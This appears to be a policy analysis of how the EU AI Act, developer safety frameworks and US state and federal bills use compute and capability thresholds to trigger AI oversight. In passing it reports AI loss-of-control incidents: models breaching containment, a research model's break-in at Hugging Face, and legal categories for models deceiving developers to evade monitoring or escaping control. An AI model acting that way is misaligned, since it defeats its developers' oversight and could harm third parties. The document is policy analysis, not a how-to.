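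Even the largest ESM3 model used only about a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption of high-impact capabilities, so it would be classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it individually. To do that, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be better than any chatbot at designing proteins, but it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The Act does not say whether excellence in one skill is enough for equivalence.

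Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could read the definition broadly and designate ESM3. It could revise its guidelines so that a model counts as general-purpose if it does many different things within one field. The EU could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. Or it could use other laws, such as export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. They favour designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines, because the Commission could do both without new legislation.

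An amendment would take longer but would fit the problem better. Many specialist models perform several tasks within their field. A weather model, for example, can predict rain, wind and the paths of storms, so it might also count as general-purpose under the revised guidelines, which would bring documentation and copyright duties. A power to designate specialist models directly would let the Commission regulate the few dangerous ones and leave the rest alone. The EU could have created this power when it amended the Act in 2026, but it left Article 51 unchanged.

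### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

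The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned recent loss-of-control incidents. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Because the trigger was general, the office had a continuing relationship with both companies before anyone knew which danger it would need to ask about.

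The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. One forecast is that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which would mean roughly three to eight models per staff member if the unit stayed the same size. The 2026 amendment requires the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

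A small staff has to rely on what developers report. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* warns that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare. Its signatories, who include three civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Reliance on self-reporting affects the trigger itself, because a developer that understates its compute may never come to the unit's attention.

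### Whether to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a full revision of the law. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a measure that updates details of a law, whenever this is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objected, a new figure adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect between March and June 2027, or earlier if both institutions approved it sooner.

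The pressure to use this power dates from at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Article 52 already allows this, but only in exceptional cases, and the developer must make the case.

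The Commission has studied whether to change the compute threshold but has not committed to doing so. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not promised a new figure, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

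A higher threshold would save work for the AI Office and developers whose models are well behind the frontier. At 10²⁶, however, the presumption would probably no longer cover GPT-5, judging by Epoch AI's rough compute estimates. GPT-5 would still have had high-impact capabilities when it came out, since it was among the best models. But OpenAI would have had to acknowledge this without having crossed a compute threshold, or the Commission would have had to designate the model.

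Making rebuttal easier would remove outdated models from the category while leaving the burden of proof on the developer. A company could submit benchmark results showing that its model was far behind the leaders, and the office could check them much faster than it could investigate a model from scratch. This seems to be the safer change for a regulator with 36 evaluators. It would work best if the Commission first specified which benchmarks it would accept and how far behind a model had to be.

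Raising the threshold would instead make designation more important, because the Commission would have to identify the efficient models that now fell below it. The note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

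## How developers' safety frameworks combine the two

Under the AI Act, a count of operations comes first and the assessment of particular dangers follows. Developers' safety frameworks consist mainly of thresholds for biology, hacking and a few other domains, but the leading developers have all based much of their decision about which versions of a model to test, and when, on a general measure of how far the model has advanced. They have to make that decision before they know what each version can do, because thorough testing takes weeks.

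### How much growth calls for new tests

The early frameworks called for new tests once effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) had grown by a set multiple. The multiple was two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic, and six in Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned new tests after every three months of fine-tuning, which can make a model much more useful with little extra compute.

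The time effective compute takes to grow by a given multiple depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

| Early rule | Multiple | Time to reach it at 9-fold a year | Time to reach it at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
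| Anthropic | 4 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

At either pace, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have reached their three-month limit first, so the multiple mattered mainly when one of them trained a much larger model in one go.

The multiple that triggers a new test also has to be smaller than the safety margin. Anthropic originally combined its fourfold rule with a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed with exactly that buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger threshold at its next test. With a sixfold rule, it would already have reached the threshold.

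These rules are general-capability triggers that require developers to run the domain tests. A fourfold rise leads to biology tests even if the model has improved only at mathematics, which wastes some effort. Failing to test after a dangerous improvement is more worrying. If a developer fine-tuned a model on virology with 1% more compute, this would barely count toward the fourfold threshold, and only the calendar limit would eventually lead to a test.

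Small updates can also keep a model below the multiple that triggers full testing. In the following example, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between two, four and six. Suppose a developer updates its model every month, each time multiplying its effective compute by 1.3. If the developer compares each version with its predecessor, it never reaches even the twofold multiple, although after a year the model has about 23 times its original effective compute (1.3¹²). If it compares each version with the last one that went through full testing, the third update passes the twofold multiple, the sixth passes the fourfold and the seventh passes the sixfold.

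### Why developers stopped counting

In October 2024 Anthropic extended its calendar limit from three months to six but kept the fourfold multiple. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and had found that the three-month cycle made its teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

Anthropic's current policy does not include the multiple. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

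OpenAI's April 2025 framework doesn't set a numerical multiple either. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. Google's test is also qualitative, requiring a full reassessment of a later version if its abilities have grown materially.

Effective compute had become harder to use by then because developers were putting much more effort into post-training, and the resulting gains are difficult to express as an equivalent amount of pre-training. Anthropic said it loosened other testing rules in 2024 because specific methods can go out of date as research advances. A verbal standard stays useful for longer than a numerical one, but it lets the developer decide what counts as significant. It also requires measurement, since OpenAI can learn that an update has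 improved capabilities more than expected only by testing it, most likely with cheap general benchmarks.

The problem of small steps remains because Anthropic compares a new model with all those it has publicly analysed, including in a system card (the technical document that accompanies a release). If each monthly update in the example came with such an analysis, no update would be more than 1.3 times ahead of the most recently analysed model. The next Risk Report would cover the accumulated change, but it could be six months away. Effective compute grows threefold in six months at the ordinary pace and ninefold at double the pace, so a fixed calendar allows more growth between tests when progress is faster. A trigger set at a multiple of effective compute would instead lead to more frequent tests as progress sped up.

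### One domain that affects all the others

The frameworks list automated AI research as a domain alongside biology and cyberattacks, but a model that is good at AI research can help make its successor better at everything. Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research partly because automating it could, by itself, speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

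The three developers define the danger differently. The Google DeepMind thresholds below come from its September 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Test of ability | Test of speed | Speed compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |
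| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent that outperforms human research scientists | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Models can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | AI has substantially accelerated progress, for example twofold | 2020–2024 |

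The tests of ability are domain-specific, since a developer can test a model directly on research tasks. For the tests of speed, a developer measures how fast general capability is rising across successive models and then attributes the rise to a cause. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold, and probably Google DeepMind's, but would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Of the three speed tests, only Anthropic's can be met by a speedup that a company expects but has not yet observed.

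Anthropic has had trouble settling its definition. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with a lower level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible. METR criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report that spring for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automated it.

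In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that "double" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In a July revision, it added that the threshold requires an actual rise in the pace. If obstacles halved Anthropic's progress and AI tools doubled it again, the pace would be unchanged, so the company would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that if such forces keep cancelling out, there is a strong case for expecting the trend to continue, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the speed test depend on the company's circumstances as well as its models, so the same models could cross the threshold at a company with fewer obstacles.

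### Anthropic's approach to a doubling

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the company close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

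METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

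METR published its broader assessment of Anthropic on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark index discussed earlier, which gave a figure of 1.9, was only part of their evidence.

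Even the index result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only released models could have concluded that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, and would therefore have struggled to apply Anthropic's trigger.

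The threshold also requires a plausible link to automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it by 80%. But METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

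Staff surveys do little to settle the matter. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. If that speed-up applied to half the time a project takes, and the other half was spent waiting for training runs, the project would finish only about 1.8 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an earlier Anthropic survey mostly captured "vibes" and did not clearly correspond to any particular measure of uplift.

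METR's comparison also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's policy, which compares against the fastest sustained progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If Anthropic's fastest such period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a twofold acceleration would become 1.67-fold. But AI may already have sped up progress during METR's baseline period. If it had added 10% to the pace, the acceleration over progress without AI would be 2.2-fold. The published evidence is compatible with a doubling but cannot establish one under the policy's definition.

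### What the public could not see

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the main omissions were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These details matter a great deal for a trigger based on expected progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind this finding.

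Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research could increase the risk the threshold concerns. It supports showing the evidence to a regulator or a second reviewer in confidence, but it doesn't make METR's conclusion easier for the public to check.

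METR disclosed that a planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety was dropped by the company before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

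### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argued on 6 November from the published version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

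Acting on a forecast mainly gives a developer more time to build safeguards. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include unusual research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of all critical AI development, which it would analyse with AI. If such a safeguard took six months to build and Anthropic started only once a test had confirmed a doubling, its effective compute would grow ninefold before the safeguard was ready. OpenAI's speed test for its "Critical" level would be met even later, because it requires the company to sustain a fivefold acceleration for several months.

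A test result is easier to challenge than a forecast, because another evaluator can repeat the test. Nobody can refute a forecast on the day a company makes it, and the best evidence for it may be trade secrets. A company therefore has more freedom to choose when it crosses a threshold that depends on a forecast. Anthropic made its statement while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Fast progress might attract investors, but a company can also face legal action for misleading them, so the share sale gave Anthropic no clear incentive to exaggerate or understate its progress.

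Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. A trigger based solely on that prediction would have missed the acceleration METR later estimated. Anthropic's wording reduces this danger because either an observation or an expectation can activate the trigger. Accepting either should lead to fewer missed cases but more false alarms, which is reasonable when the duty is to prepare safeguards. If the duty were to halt development, a mistaken forecast would do much more harm.

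Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to halt. It has committed to delaying development if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also committed to delaying if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Outside these cases, the clearest procedural consequence is that an external reviewer must examine any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model.

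But the policy is unclear about which model that would be. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research, while the speed test measures the whole company's progress. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable. An outsider could answer that the current models are producing the acceleration, so the duty applies to them. Tying the duty to the company's status would avoid this dispute.

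### When ability rises but no threshold is met

A model can improve at almost everything and still stay below every domain threshold. If such a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must analyse its risks but, as under its previous policy, does not have to add safeguards. OpenAI and Google also mostly respond with more testing. Whether the model gets stronger safeguards depends on the results of these assessments.

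Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the levels of autonomy it had first considered did not justify those safeguards, and made this broad ability a checkpoint that leads to further evaluation and faster preparation.

The current policy also has a threshold that applies when people rely heavily on an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, so that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. An existing model could cross this threshold without improving, and without any change in its effective compute, if a company gave it more access. Anthropic responds by describing its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports.

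OpenAI went further in the monitoring rule it adopted after the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability triggers a safeguard directly. A crude measure is acceptable here because monitoring a harmless model takes computing power but doesn't stop anyone from using it.

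## American laws and bills

The first American rule for frontier models had both a general trigger and one specific to biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions to replace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

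The 10²³-operation threshold is a mixed trigger because it covers only models trained on data from a particular domain, and then separates those models by how many operations their training took. For example, the largest version of the protein-design model ESM3 probably took about 10²⁴ operations and would have exceeded the threshold by a factor of ten. The smallest version, the one anyone can download, would have been far below it.

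The word "mainly" also created a loophole. A developer with 500 billion tokens of protein data could have added 600 billion tokens of ordinary text, so that sequences no longer made up most of the training data. This would have roughly doubled the compute, but the order would then have covered the model only above 10²⁶ operations. None of the state laws that followed has a separate threshold for biology.

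In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which attached heavier duties to a general trigger. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut these models down and to withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶-operation threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a crude threshold does less damage than it would have under SB 1047.

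### Three state laws with one definition

Only California's law is in effect. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the overhauled version with California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

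| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
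| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

All three laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

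A developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every developer over the compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois forbid these larger developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee.

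### From a count of operations to named harms

Once a developer is covered, its duties concern "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a short list. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version of the bill, the list reads:

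- providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A general trigger therefore leads to duties about specific harms, as in the EU. But the EU's Code of Practice also includes manipulation, which is missing from the American list. The American wording on cyberattacks is also narrow. A model that coaches a human hacker through an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition, since the first item covers only the four kinds of weapon and the second covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of a similar danger.

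The states require a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to apply safeguards based on the results. They don't set capability thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. The tests can change without new legislation, but two companies with equally capable models can set different thresholds and both comply.

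Some of the definitions would miss events that lawmakers probably want reported. The Illinois text counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute whether that had happened.

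### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, tried to close the largest gap in a compute threshold by also counting any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. By the time Hochul signed the act in December 2025, this clause applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

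This clause was a general-capability trigger based on what a model was distilled from. Suppose a company distils a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations into one trained with 2 × 10²⁴. The new model is 50 times below the compute threshold, but the clause would have covered it if the distillation cost enough. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

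The distillation clause disappeared because Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's SB 53, which never had one. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft replaced the original text with language almost identical to SB 53. When she signed the bill in December, Hochul complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She does not seem to have given a separate reason for dropping distillation. One of Transformer's sources complained that "they just let China off the hook."

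A model distilled from a frontier model may not keep any of its dangerous skills, and an outsider would have trouble proving that a company trained on another's outputs. These were reasons to remove the distillation clause, but the $5 million floor already exempted most small projects, and the amended law doesn't replace the clause with anything. The same amendments removed the annual audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

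New York also replaced its original test for which companies to cover. The first version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models because, as Skadden explains, most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. Under the new test of $500 million in revenue, a heavily funded laboratory that has nothing to sell falls into the lighter category.

### Two federal bills and a third from Anthropic

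In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the draft borrows most of its frontier provisions from the states, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that even its lowest tier covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Developers with more than $500 million would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check their safety work every six months. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

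The two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It classifies developers by their spending as well as their revenue over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Three invented companies, each with a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations, show how much these tests matter.

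| Company | State laws | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $8 billion a year; $20 billion spent on AI in three years | Large | Large | Very large |
| Revenue of $200 million a year; $2 billion spent | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large |
| Revenue of $10 million a year; $3 billion spent | Basic duties | Not covered | Basic duties |

The third company would have the lightest duties under every rule even if all the models were identical or its own were the best. Lawmakers have reasons to regulate companies instead of models, but revenue measures what a developer can afford and how many customers it reaches, and is a poor indicator of what its model can do.

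The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk differently from the states in two ways that affect the trigger. It adds cyber weapons to the first item on the list, so coaching a human hacker could count. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available", which could include fairly basic advice if people could not get it elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act restores the condition, dropped in the Great American AI Act draft, that the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to extort $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the damage would be $2 billion, and a court might have to decide whether that was one incident.

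A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if it injured no one. If the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had used more than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report the break-in than under the state laws.

The heaviest duties depend on a judgement of risk. A very large developer would have to retain an independent verifier to assess whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, would pass if the verifier accepted that its benefits were worth $5 billion. Nobody can estimate such a chance well, so the outcome would depend heavily on which verifier the company hired.

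The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This power would apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

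The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and has taken no further action on it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's bill, which Politico obtained in October, sets a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This resembles a June proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for outside testing of models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.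 The government could block a model only for risks in those areas, so the proposal used a general trigger for testing and domain-specific triggers for blocking.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, criticized the lower threshold the day after the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

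The point about cost is sound. Suppose testing in each of Amodei's four areas takes ten specialists a week. At the hourly rates used earlier, that would cost $240,000 to $400,000 in total. A training run of 10²⁵ operations now costs less than $4 million in chips, so testing would add at least 6–10% to that cost. For a run of 10²⁷ operations at the same price per operation, testing would add about 0.1% or less.

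Sacks's claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to support. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 33 models Epoch AI had counted above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025 came from only 12 developers. The number is rising quickly, so Sacks may be right about "eventually", but most technology start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one of this size.

Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A fuller defence of the lower threshold is that compute tracks ability only loosely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would raise a score from 50% to about 83%. But they also found 41-fold differences in efficiency within one company, so a developer could make up much of Sacks's hundredfold gap through better methods. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably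 have missed GPT-5.

Sacks objects to regulating models needlessly, while supporters of the lower threshold worry about missing dangerous ones. An inexpensive first test on general benchmarks would help with both problems, since a start-up whose model did badly could skip specialist testing. Adding a revenue or spending threshold would also meet the objection about start-ups, but it would exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

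Sacks would prefer to have no approval regime. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports the view that product liability should discipline developers instead. Liability needs no threshold because it applies once harm occurs. But it works poorly for the harms these bills address, because a company worth $500 million cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, and its owners would not have to cover the rest.

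### Federal action without a written threshold

According to *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026), Anthropic told the administration about Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. In June, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which some frontier developers share models with the government before release. The Future of Privacy Forum says the framework is meant to assess national security and cybersecurity.

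On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

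The named danger was probably hacking, since Mythos had alarmed officials and banks because of its cyber abilities and the June order concerns cybersecurity. But the framework is for frontier developers, so general ability still seems to determine whose models the government examines. The government does not appear to have published a threshold for either cyber ability or general ability, so outsiders cannot tell how the two criteria work together. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were withholding details of how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

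A developer in this position can't know before a training run whether it can sell the result. It doesn't know which ability to test for or what safeguard would satisfy the government. Other companies can't learn from Anthropic's case. Customers who built products on the two models lost access for 19 days. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that without a clear statute, both governments and developers are uncertain how to manage advanced systems. An unwritten trigger also makes favouritism hard to detect. In June, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

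One advantage of discretion was that an official could act on any serious danger, even one that no rule listed. The written rules of the time would have been little use against a model like Mythos, because Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold and the state laws barely cover help to human hackers.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would keep some of this speed but require a stated basis, conditions for lifting the order and court review. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June withdrawal, so the power would not necessarily be milder. The bill would also make this power the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

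### Amodei's speed limit

By November, Amodei wanted the law to govern how developers build models as well as how they release them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. If a company produced such a model every 90 days, the legal wait would take up at least two-thirds of the time between models, and Anthropic's voluntary wait would take up about a sixth.

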